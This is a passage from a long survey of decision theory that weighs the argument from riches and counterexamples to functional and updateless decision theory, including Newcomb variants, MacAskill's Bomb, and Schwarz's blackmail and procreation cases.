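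All three are contradictory, so no such predictor can exist. An EDT agent may be unlucky, but when she chooses, she can't expect riches to come with the act her theory rules out. A CDT agent can, and in Newcomb's problem she does. Lewis called the result a "standoff", in which one-boxers may go on thinking that their wealth proves something and two-boxers may go on denying it.

### Blue eyes and equal opportunity

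Wells tries to resolve the dispute with a parallel case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the day before the choice, a reliable observer looked at the agent's eyes. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged them blue and left it empty otherwise. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box and usually gets $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

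Blue is far richer, yet he throws away $1,000 every month. Even EDT prescribes two-boxing here, because an agent who already knows her eye color learns nothing about the box from her own choice. If an "insane theory" prescribes one-boxing in Bluecomb and its followers mostly have blue eyes, they will be richer than everyone else, but their eye color explains this better than their rationality does.

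Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans each agent's brain for a property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then rich because people with E often get a chance at the million, just as people with blue eyes do in Bluecomb.

Wells does accept some arguments from riches. In his Coin Toss case, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and an agent can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average, while Dudley pays and loses $2,000. Both get the check equally often, so it is reasonable to blame Dudley's losses on his choices. Wells treats wealth as evidence of rationality only when the agents have had an equal opportunity to succeed.

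Yudkowsky had already objected to this kind of comparison in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). He grants that a powerful being could reward people for having a certain gene, or for picking whichever option comes last in the alphabet. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards anyone who takes one box, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent never envies another person's mere choice, because she could make that choice herself. He also quotes a reply from the philosopher James Joyce, whose two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she wishes she were the one-boxing type. Joyce says that she envies the options such people get, but still thinks she chose well given her own.

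Eye color differs from a disposition to one-box in at least one respect. If Green became a one-boxer, the observer would still see green eyes, and Green would lose $1,000 a month. But if a two-boxer became a committed one-boxer before the scan, and the scan detected the change, she would find the million. Causal theorists accept this and agree that she should commit herself if she can do so before the scan, but they hold that afterwards it is too late.

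The dispute is therefore about what counts as an opportunity. Following Lewis, Wells defines an agent's circumstances as whatever does not causally depend on her present act. By that definition, the one-boxer and the two-boxer had unequal opportunities. An FDT agent would say that the contents of the box depended on the output of each agent's decision function, so both had the same opportunity and the two-boxer wasted it. Bluecomb shows that being richer does not prove that an agent is rational. But unless one accepts a causal account of opportunity, it does not show that the argument fails in Newcomb's problem.

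### "Utility achieved" and fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument to defend FDT against both causal and evidential decision theory. They judge an agent by "utility achieved", meaning the average utility we would expect her to get if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly. They say the best sort of agent by this measure takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

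The result for smoking depends on what is compared. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion. With the payoffs given earlier, the averages are:

- Smokers: $1,000 + 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $109,000
- Abstainers: 0.892 × $1,000,000 = $892,000

An argument from riches that compared people by their acts would tell everyone to abstain. Yudkowsky and Soares need to compare sorts of agent instead. If half of the people in a community have the lesion whichever theory they follow, a community of FDT agents who all smoke will average $501,000, and a community of EDT agents who all abstain will average $500,000. (Greene's experimental approach makes the same choice when it varies theories instead of acts.)

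No theory can do best in every situation, because a predictor could punish the followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. It is a bad rule, but its followers would prosper if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. FDT agents would likewise do badly if a mind reader gave $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT, or only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem.

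Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict the claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand. Like Greene's condition of theory-extensionality, this excludes problems that reward the agent for using a particular theory but keeps Newcomb's problem. It also excludes problems that penalize her for what she would do in some other dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they could not construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival.

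Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't yet define fairness, and give a case that shows why. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoffs depend only on behavior, so the game meets the informal definition of fairness. Yet Fiona always loses, while a CDT agent may win. They think the game is intuitively unfair to her, and that we should compare her result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of himself. But they have no general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

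The phrase "the dilemma at hand" is also ambiguous. In transparent Newcomb, an agent who sees the million may think that her dilemma is whether to leave $1,000 behind, and that the forecast is only part of its history. In that dilemma, two-boxers do better. For an FDT agent, the dilemma includes the forecast and the case in which the box is empty. A causal theorist could even call a problem fair only if payoffs depend on what the agent's act causes, which would make ordinary Newcomb's problem unfair. Each definition favors the theory that inspired it. Until someone finds independent grounds for choosing among them, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem gives a causal theorist little reason to change her mind.

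### Cases where evidential theorists end up poorer

EDT's followers face another problem with the argument from riches, because they do not always end up richest even when luck is evenly spread. Wells constructs such a case by adding a predictor and a light to Coin Toss.

A coin toss determines the contents of the box, as before. The predictor then foresees whether the agent will pay for the box. If the box holds the check and he foresees that she will take it for free, he turns the light on. If the box holds the invoice and he foresees that she will pay, he turns the light off. In the other two cases, he tosses a coin to set the light. The agent may look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

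Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent looks. Her conditional expectations are:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, paying would prove that the box holds the check, while taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice. If the light is off, taking the box for free would prove that it holds the invoice. So she pays in both cases and loses an average of $2,000. Foreseeing this, she pays the $2,000 fee to keep herself from looking. She then takes the box for free and, counting the fee, loses an average of $1,000. A CDT agent gets the check just as often, half of the time, but never pays and so gains an average of $1,000.

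Ahmed objects that the two agents face different problems, because the EDT agent expects to follow EDT at the second stage and the CDT agent expects to follow CDT. Weatherson replies that this objection would also undermine the original argument, since in Newcomb's problem a one-boxer expects the opaque box to be full and a two-boxer expects it to be empty.

To avoid the objection altogether, he offers another game. A fair coin lands, and only the Chooser sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down". A Demon, who has accurately predicted her strategy, hears the announcement and tries to guess how the coin landed. The Chooser's payoffs are:

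| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible theory prescribes "Up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent reasons that if she says "Up", the Demon will have foreseen it and will have to guess at random, so she can expect 34. If she says "Down", he will guess tails and she will get 44. So she says "Down", which reveals that the coin landed tails. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, so over many games she averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42.

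Weatherson compares her with a follower of a version of CDT proposed by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. This agent says "Up" on tails, so the Demon learns nothing about the coin. She averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

Weatherson does not take this as support for Gallow's theory. If the 400 were below 60, the EDT agent would do better, though neither agent would choose differently. That payoff is possible only if the coin lands heads, and the agents disagree only about what to do if it lands tails. So which theory the argument from riches favors depends on a payoff that is irrelevant, under both theories, to the choice they disagree about. Weatherson concludes that EDT's defenders cannot coherently use the argument, and he suspects the same is true for defenders of any theory that evaluates each choice only by the consequences still possible at that point.

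He explicitly allows for theories that do not work this way, such as the one Levinstein and Soares defend as FDT. An agent who ranks whole policies before the toss would say "Up" on both heads and tails when the payoff is 400. If the payoff fell below 60, she would say "Down" on tails instead. The payoff affects her choice because she is choosing for heads and tails together.

### What "more utility" could mean

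The philosopher William MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on one standard. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, collects passages in which they praise FDT for achieving more utility, and finds several different measures:

- how much utility agents who follow the theory end up with
- how much they average if they face one dilemma repeatedly
- how much they get "in expectation", with no statement of when, or by which probabilities
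- how much the theory tends to achieve in practice
- how well the theory does in fair dilemmas
- how well the agent does in possible worlds other than her own

He takes the first to be the main one: which theory would bring an agent the most utility over her life if she ran it? Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He adds that no human could do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires at every moment. The best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rough rules, so none of the three theories is best by this measure.

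He says less about the others. Averages over repeated trials raise much the same problems as lifetime totals. He isn't convinced that an agent should be judged by how she fares in worlds she isn't in, and he notes that CDT and EDT could also do well by that standard if one chose the right worlds. As for fair dilemmas, a causal theorist believes that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so saying that FDT "appears to be superior" there assumes that she is wrong.

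Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He concedes that FDT is vague, but says this was partly intentional because "FDT" was meant to cover several theories. He thinks UDT supplies the missing standard. In his account, UDT gets the most utility in the sense that its policy has the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior. He limits this claim to single-player games and sets aside uncertainty about logic.

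MacAskill thought that the following example refuted an earlier version of this answer. Suppose an agent's prior is that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill says that the avocado sandwich is the better choice according to her prior, but that she should obviously choose hummus.

Demski responds that the standard ranks policies rather than individual choices. Suppose the prior gives a 60% chance that she will prefer avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. "Always take avocado" is then worth 0.6, and "take whichever I find I prefer" is worth 1. Under the second policy, she takes hummus if she learns that she likes it better. MacAskill's objection fails because nothing in the case depends on what she would have done had her tastes been different.

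### Transparent Newcomb as a game tree

Choosing by the prior and choosing by the evidence come apart in transparent Newcomb. One can draw the problem as a game tree for a single player, with three steps:

1. Inside the predictor's forecast, a model of the agent sees both boxes full and takes one or both.
2. With probability 0.99, the predictor follows this forecast, filling box B if the model took one box and leaving it empty if the model took both. With probability 0.01, she makes a mistake and does the opposite.
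3. The real agent sees whether box B is full, and takes one box or both.

The agent's policy must prescribe the same act in step 1 as it does in step 3 when the box is full, because the model and the agent see the same thing. Game theorists say that the two points belong to one information set. There are four policies:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| one box | both boxes | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
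| one box | one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| both boxes | one box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The first policy is best, and the prior-optimal agent follows it. But when she is looking at a full box, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so following her policy means giving up $1,000 that she can see.

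To understand why this happens, let q be the probability that the box is full. The value of a policy is

q × (payoff when full) + (1 − q) × (payoff when empty).

In an ordinary problem, q does not depend on the policy, so the agent can improve each payoff separately, and the policy that is best by the prior is also best after she has looked. In transparent Newcomb, q is 0.99 if she would take one box on seeing the million, and 0.01 if she would take both. One-boxing lowers the payoff at the full box by $1,000 but makes the full box 99 times as likely. With these stakes, one-boxing is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

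If many CDT and UDT agents face this problem, the richest individuals will be the few CDT agents who find box B full and take both boxes, although CDT agents as a group will be much poorer than UDT agents. Anyone who compares the groups will prefer UDT. But an agent who already sees the million might ask why group averages should matter to her now.

Demski answers that every statement of a decision problem should say how agents get into the problem. He calls this the problem's "construction" and judges agents by how well they deal with all of it. He applies this to MacAskill's Bomb case, in which the agent knows from the outset that she is in an unlucky branch. A statement that begins with the bomb already in the box leaves out most of the tree of possible situations, which is needed to calculate the probabilities.

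This makes the standard exact, and it lets us compare the values of different policies in a given tree without imagining a fixed program giving a different output. But "UDT does best by the prior" is then true by definition, so it can't persuade someone who thinks an agent should choose based on what she now knows.

The tree also assumes the relation that logical counterfactuals are supposed to explain, because whoever drew it had to decide that the forecast and the real choice belong to one information set. That decision is easy if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, but harder if she uses a rough model or guesses from the agent's past behavior. A causal theorist would start the tree after the predictor has left, with the box already full or empty.

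Someone can accept the tree without accepting FDT's counterfactuals. MacDermott and colleagues showed that updateless versions of CDT and EDT also take one box here. Prior-optimality supports choosing by policy, but in this problem it doesn't settle which kind of conditional the agent should use to evaluate her policies.

### Does every measure of winning assume a decision theory?

Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed way to measure which decision theory performs better, even in a single problem, and that finding one may be as hard as settling the dispute between the theories. Performance means how much an agent gets compared with what she would have got otherwise, and the theories disagree about that comparison. Isaacs and Levinstein similarly argue that every sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard.

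Causal theorists can propose their own measure of success. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) imagines a debate in which a two-boxer comes to accept that rationality has something to do with long-run riches. She judges agents by how much wealth they create, not how much they have. By that standard, a one-boxer who passes up $1,000 every month deserves little credit, however rich she is.

Very different agents can meet a weaker standard, which requires only that they avoid strategies certain to leave them worse off than some alternative. An agent meets it as long as her behavior looks like the maximization of expected utility under some prior. The standard also isn't neutral between the theories, because they disagree about which strategies are certain to do worse. A two-boxer says that one-boxing is certain to cost her $1,000, while an FDT agent who faces a perfect predictor says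 that two-boxing is certain to cost her $999,000.

Past success can't settle the matter either. A method's record is a good guide only if whatever made it succeed still applies, and we can't use the record to show this without assuming it. Methods with long-run guarantees need many attempts and rewards the agent can observe, so they help little with a choice she will make only once. Using success to choose a decision theory requires some principle that doesn't itself rest on success, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses or a view about which comparisons matter.

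Yudkowsky is suspicious of arguments like these. He warns against defining the winner as anyone other than the agent "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". It would be absurd to protest that people who refuse to jump off a cliff have an unfair advantage over people who jump. He suggests starting with the agents who leave with the most money, working out what they have in common, and only then deciding what to call reasonable.

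His warning does count against a theorist who changes her definition of success every time her followers lose. But in Bluecomb, Blue ends up richest, and everyone agrees that he chooses badly. To exclude Blue, Yudkowsky has to say that the observer rewards eyes and the predictor rewards choices, and we can't learn that from how much money each agent ends up with.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further, arguing that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. On this view, disputes about the best theory are more like disputes about the best programming language than about the chemical structure of benzene. Yet one programming language can clearly be better than another for a given job. Someone who has to fix an agent's policy before a predictor examines it has good reason to rank policies by the prior, whatever she thinks about rational choice in general. The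 argument from riches is strongest for that job, and weaker as advice to someone who can already see the million.

### A population in which CDT agents do better

UDT does not always come out ahead, even when the task is to choose a theory in advance. One of the unsolved problems in Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) concerns a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents. The agents meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once, without knowing who follows which theory, and the CDT agents do better.

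Dai gives no payoffs, but we can use those from Soares and Fallenstein's version. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let u be the share of UDT agents in a large population. They all reason alike, so they will all cooperate or all defect. If they cooperate, each gets 2 against another UDT agent and 0 against a CDT agent, for an average of 2u. If they defect, everyone gets 1. So they cooperate as long as they make up more than half of the population.

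The CDT agents defect. Each gets 3 from a UDT agent and 1 from another CDT agent, for an average of

3u + (1 − u) = 1 + 2u.

A CDT agent always gets 1 more than a UDT agent. When 95% of the population follows UDT, the UDT agents average 1.9 and the CDT agents average 2.9.

A UDT agent can't improve her result by switching to defection, because the other UDT agents would switch too, and she would get 1 instead of 1.9. Her choice is the best available by her own theory, but she still earns less than the CDT agents around her. In Topper's first simulation, FDT agents prospered because they could usually recognize each other, which the UDT agents here can't do. If agents multiplied according to their earnings, CDT would spread until only half of the population followed UDT. The UDT agents would then have no reason to cooperate, and everyone would get 1.

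It is unclear whether the game is fair. The payoffs depend only on what the players do, not on which theory they follow. But the UDT agent's choice is tied to the choices of almost everyone she might meet, while the CDT agent's is not, so the UDT agent is in a position like Fiona's in the game against her own copy. A defender of UDT could ask for the reverse comparison, with a few UDT agents among many CDT agents. In that population everyone defects and gets 1, so the UDT agents do as well as the rest.

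The case also complicates Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about the beloved daughter. If a mother in the first population could choose a theory for her child without affecting anyone else's choice, she would pick CDT, since it brings 2.9 and UDT only 1.9. But if all the other parents reason as she does, every child will follow CDT and get 1. Whether she should take this into account depends on whether she should treat the other parents' decisions as tied to her own, and CDT and UDT differ on that.

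## When does a counterexample count against updateless decision theory?

A counterexample to a decision theory is a case in which following the theory seems plainly wrong. Critics of UDT and FDT often use counterexamples because, unlike the argument from riches, they don't require a general measure of success. The critic specifies a case, works out what the theory recommends, and argues that the recommendation is unacceptable. A defender can dispute any of these steps by arguing that the case is impossible or incomplete, that the theory recommends something else, or that the recommendation is right even though it looks wrong.

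### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

The best-known example is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but may contain a live bomb, which would burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent's choice and put a bomb in Left if and only if she foresaw the agent taking Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. She left a note explaining that she foresaw Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

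To work out what UDT recommends, suppose that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Let B be the loss from burning to death, measured in dollars. By the prior, the expected costs are:

- Policy of taking Left: 10^−24 × B
- Policy of taking Right: about $100

An agent who would take Left almost always finds it empty and pays nothing, while an agent who would take Right almost always finds a bomb in Left and pays to take Right. Left is the cheaper policy unless burning is worse than losing about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. If the agent values her life at $10 million, the expected cost of the Left policy is $10^−17. So a UDT agent takes Left, even when she sees the bomb there.

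This result depends on the tiny error rate. For an agent who values her life at $10 million, Left is the better policy only if the predictor is wrong less than about once in 100,000 cases. If the predictor were 99% accurate, as in Newcomb's problem, a UDT agent would pay the $100. She would also pay if she thought burning was worse than losing any amount of money.

If the agent sees the bomb, Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100, and nothing she does now can remove the bomb. CDT and EDT agents take Right. MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what situation she is in and how much utility each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, because agents need expected utility only when they are uncertain.

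Some philosophers hold that a good reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. A little doubt makes no difference in Bomb, because taking Left would have an expected cost of $100,000 even if the agent thought there was only a 1% chance that it held a bomb.

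UDT agents also violate Guaranteed Payoffs when they pay in counterfactual mugging or leave $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb. Several commenters on MacAskill's essay argue that these violations count against the principle. For example, the principle forbids paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, so the driver will usually leave its followers in the desert.

A commenter called Vaniver, who worked on FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a similar case. A good predictor bets $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin. When the agent wins, the predictor pays only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who always pays her losses gains an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out whenever she loses, so the predictor never pays her and she gains nothing.

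Another commenter gives an example without a special predictor. Suppose someone cares about honesty and wants to keep any crimes secret. If she denies every crime she hasn't committed and stays silent about the rest, her silence will reveal her guilt. She may do better overall by refusing to answer even when she is innocent, although a denial would serve her better on that occasion.

The principle has a drawback in these cases, but a causal theorist accepts that drawback. As in Newcomb's problem, she recommends making a binding commitment beforehand but thinks that an agent who made none should keep her money.

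### How the agent came to see the bomb

Demski accepts that UDT recommends Left and defends the recommendation by considering the problem as a whole. In the vast majority of cases, an agent who would take Left finds an empty box.

He thinks the two sides mean different things by "decision problem". Suppose someone leaves out the predictor and says only that Left holds a bomb and Right costs $100. This is still the same problem to CDT and EDT agents, but a new one to a UDT agent. She now pays the $100, because what she would do on seeing a bomb no longer affects whether there is one.

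Demski admits that this may sound like an unprincipled refusal to accept MacAskill's case. He mainly wants to show that there is a coherent sense in which Left is optimal, "whether or not one agrees with it".

His reply is strongest if the predictor never errs. An agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb would then never see one, so a scenario that puts her in front of a bomb is inconsistent. For other examples of scenarios that are inconsistent in this way, Demski refers to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Soares answers questions about FDT. But MacAskill gave his predictor an error rate. If 10^24 people who would take Left each face the predictor, we should expect about one of them to find a bomb. MacAskill is asking what that person should do, and describing everyone else's situation doesn't answer his question.

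### Gamblers and passengers

Demski compares the agent who faces the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, lost, and then complained that the bet had been irrational. Vaniver compares her to people who boarded a plane that crashed, whom it would be unfair to call morons because flying was reasonable given what they knew when they boarded. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes Vaniver's comparison and stresses that an agent who would take Left "virtually never" meets the bomb.

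In both comparisons, taking Left still turns out terribly for this agent. But the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the outcome, while the agent in Bomb knows it and can still pay $100 to live. If she takes Left, she is more like a passenger who sees that an engine is on fire and boards anyway because flying is usually safe. To match Bomb fully, the airline would also have to maintain its planes properly only for people who would board a burning one. A UDT agent thinks this detail justifies boarding, while a CDT agent thinks it no longer matters once the engine is on fire.

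The comparison with gambling also doesn't cover a case from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor then simulates the agent to see whether, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He wakes her only if he predicts that she will. His predictions are right 99.9% of the time, so an agent who would cut off her leg has a 99.9% chance of waking, and one who wouldn't has a 0.1% chance. FDT therefore recommends cutting, as long as waking and later losing the leg is worth more than about a thousandth as much as waking and keeping it.

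An FDT agent who picks up the saw thirty years later hasn't been unlucky, because nearly all agents like her wake up and face this choice, so her defender can't say that she lost a good bet. He has to compare her to Parfit's hitchhiker, who pays for her rescue after it has happened, and say that thirty years awake and whatever follows are worth losing a leg. Anyone who already thinks the hitchhiker should keep her money will find this even harder to accept.

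### What the simulation sees

Dai begins his comment on Bomb by asking what the simulated agent sees. MacAskill doesn't specify this, and UDT's recommendation depends on it.

Suppose that the simulated agent sees an empty Left box. She takes it, since it is free and safe. Unless the predictor errs, it therefore predicts Left and leaves the real Left box empty. If the real agent finds a bomb there, the predictor must have erred, and her response to the bomb did not affect the prediction. The best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. This policy has an expected cost of 10^−24 × $100, so UDT recommends taking Right when there is a bomb, and MacAskill's objection fails.

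In the discussion of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), other commenters find a further gap in the original wording, concerning the note. The agent may find no note, a note that the predictor foresaw Left, or a note that she foresaw Right. With two boxes to choose from in each situation, there are eight possible policies, including doing the opposite of the prediction in the note. If the predictor always left a truthful note, this policy would make her wrong every time, contradicting her error rate. One commenter concludes that truthful notes must be extremely rare. In his version of the problem, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note warns of a bomb.

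A critic can fill these gaps. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes a repaired version called Bomb*, which has no note and two transparent boxes. The predictor has forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Taking Right sets off a harmless glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. FDT again recommends Left, as long as the agent would rather run a one-in-10^24 risk of burning than clean her living room.

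Dai had already considered a simulation that includes a bomb, and he thinks a version of the objection succeeds in that case. An agent who sees a bomb doesn't know whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she cares only about whichever of the two she is. If she is simulated, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She therefore has no reason to take Left.

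She can't get this advice from UDT. It assigns utility to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark any of the people in it as "me", so a UDT agent has to care about her copies. Dai thinks humans plausibly do have selfish values of this kind, so he counts the case as a problem for UDT as a theory for humans. He sees no such problem for AI systems, because he thinks it wouldn't make sense to give them such values.

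Another commenter objects that even a selfish agent would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agrees, but points out that she could say she made no such commitment. He isn't sure how to answer her, unless someone can show her selfish values are mistaken.

*Critiques of FDT* instead uses the simulation to defend FDT. It argues that MacAskill is wrong to say the agent takes Left knowing she will burn, because she can't rule out that she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left saves the real agent $100 and burns nobody.

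Bentham's Bulldog replies to this defence that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is real. And one commenter asks what happens if the predictor studies the agent's brain without simulating her. The agent then has no reason to think she might be a simulation, but FDT still recommends Left, because the forecast depends on her decision function. So her uncertainty about whether she is a simulation can't be what justifies the recommendation.

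That uncertainty also would not persuade everyone to take Left. Suppose an agent expects to take Right and cares about the real agent's welfare whether or not she is the simulation. She would see a bomb once in the simulation and almost certainly again in reality, so she might give each possibility a probability of one half. Taking Left would then mean accepting a 50% chance of burning in order to save the real agent $100. Only an agent who is already confident that she would take Left can conclude that she is almost certainly simulated.

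### Schwarz's cases

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He describes an agent with a secret that would ruin her if it got out. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting people's reactions demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The agent will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the threat has already arrived and avoiding it "isn't on the table".

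The recommendation again depends on how reliable the predictor is. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000 and the blackmailer threatens 99% of the people who would pay. Paying has an expected cost of $0.99 by the prior. Refusing has a lower expected cost only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than about one in 100,000 of those who would refuse. A commenter accuses Schwarz of overlooking this, and Schwarz agrees that FDT may recommend paying a fallible blackmailer. But his objection requires only one possible blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. He also admits the case is "not much of an objection" on its own, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

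In Schwarz's Procreation case, an agent knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent who stays childless. Suppose he values a happy childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 10, and not existing at 0. FDT then recommends having children if there is more than a 90% chance that he would not have existed had it recommended otherwise.

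One commenter argues that the case is impossible. If the father had faced exactly the same choice, his existence would have depended on the grandfather's choice, and so on back through the family. The first ancestor to follow FDT had no such reason to have children and would have stayed childless. Schwarz replies that his agent only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and that this belief can be reasonable even if it is false. Another commenter says that comparing the two agents is unfair, because staying childless gives the CDT agent a happy life but probably means that the FDT agent never existed. But for a causal theorist, the FDT agent exists whatever he chooses, so he has the same options as the CDT agent. One reply posted with *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts the recommendation to procreate, arguing that agents who maximize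 expected value would do so.

The discussion below Schwarz's essay includes a smaller case. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she paid $20 only because she had worked out beforehand that FDT would recommend returning the $9, which amused her. Otherwise, she would have paid him $10. An FDT agent in Fred's place returns the $9 even though he already has the $20, because keeping $11 is better than having been paid $10.

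The case has the same structure as transparent Newcomb, but without the million dollars that makes one-boxing attractive. It also lacks the horror of Bomb. One commenter on MacAskill's essay suspects that people judge Bomb badly because they find it hard to think about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. He says most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and carried a one-in-10^24 risk of burning to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Fred's case lowers the stakes even further, and many people will still think he should keep his $9.

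Schwarz later proposed a case, Newcomb's Revenge, in which everyone agrees what to do but FDT agents end up poorer (*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, 2022). A demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she finds that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty if the agent would take one. In Newcomb's Revenge itself, everyone takes both boxes. People who would two-box in the original problem get $1,001,000, and people who would one-box get $1,000.

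Yudkowsky and Soares would call this problem unfair, but Schwarz sees no relevant difference from the original, because each demon rewards a disposition, one to one-box and the other to two-box. A reader replies that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while demons who punish it are rare. That might be a good reason to want to be a one-boxer in our world, but it doesn't support the claim that FDT does best in every fair problem.

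### Counterexamples to CDT and EDT

UDT's rivals face counterexamples too. The standard one against EDT is the smoking lesion. *Egan and Agents* discusses a gentler version from Huw Price, in which a condition that leads to migraines also makes people crave chocolate. Chocolate doesn't cause migraines, so a chocolate lover has no reason to give it up. On the usual analysis, an EDT agent gives it up anyway, because eating it would be evidence that a migraine is coming.

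Price and Ahmed dispute the derivation. Schwarz thinks they argue convincingly that such cases would have to be very unusual for EDT to give the wrong advice. *Egan and Agents* instead revises the theory. The agent first asks whether her evidence would mislead her about something her choice can't affect, such as whether she already has the condition. If so, she calculates as though it were equally likely whatever she did, and eats the chocolate.

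The philosopher Andy Egan aimed a series of cases at CDT. In the most famous, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose he values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100 and leaving things as they are at 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but if he learned that he had pressed the button, he would raise this to 90%. The expected values of pressing are:

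- CDT: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9
- EDT: 0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 100 = −89

So a CDT agent presses the button and an EDT agent doesn't. Egan thinks pressing is irrational. Some causal theorists answer that Paul should keep updating his beliefs while he deliberates. As he becomes inclined to press, he should suspect that he is a psychopath, and once he thinks this more than about 9% likely, he shouldn't press, according to CDT. FDT doesn't clearly do better. If being a psychopath, like having the lesion, doesn't depend on the output of Paul's decision function, an FDT agent has the same reason to press as a CDT agent.

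A commenter on Schwarz's first essay proposed a less fanciful case. Three identical autopilots fly a plane by majority vote, so that two can outvote one that breaks down. Each autopilot can predict that the other two will agree, so its own command will make no difference. If it followed CDT, it would have no reason to prefer steering correctly to steering into the sea. Schwarz finds a version with three human pilots perplexing for CDT. The commenter thinks FDT might do even worse, because an autopilot that supposes its function had a different output might also have to suppose that all three gave different commands in the past, which would contradict its instruments.

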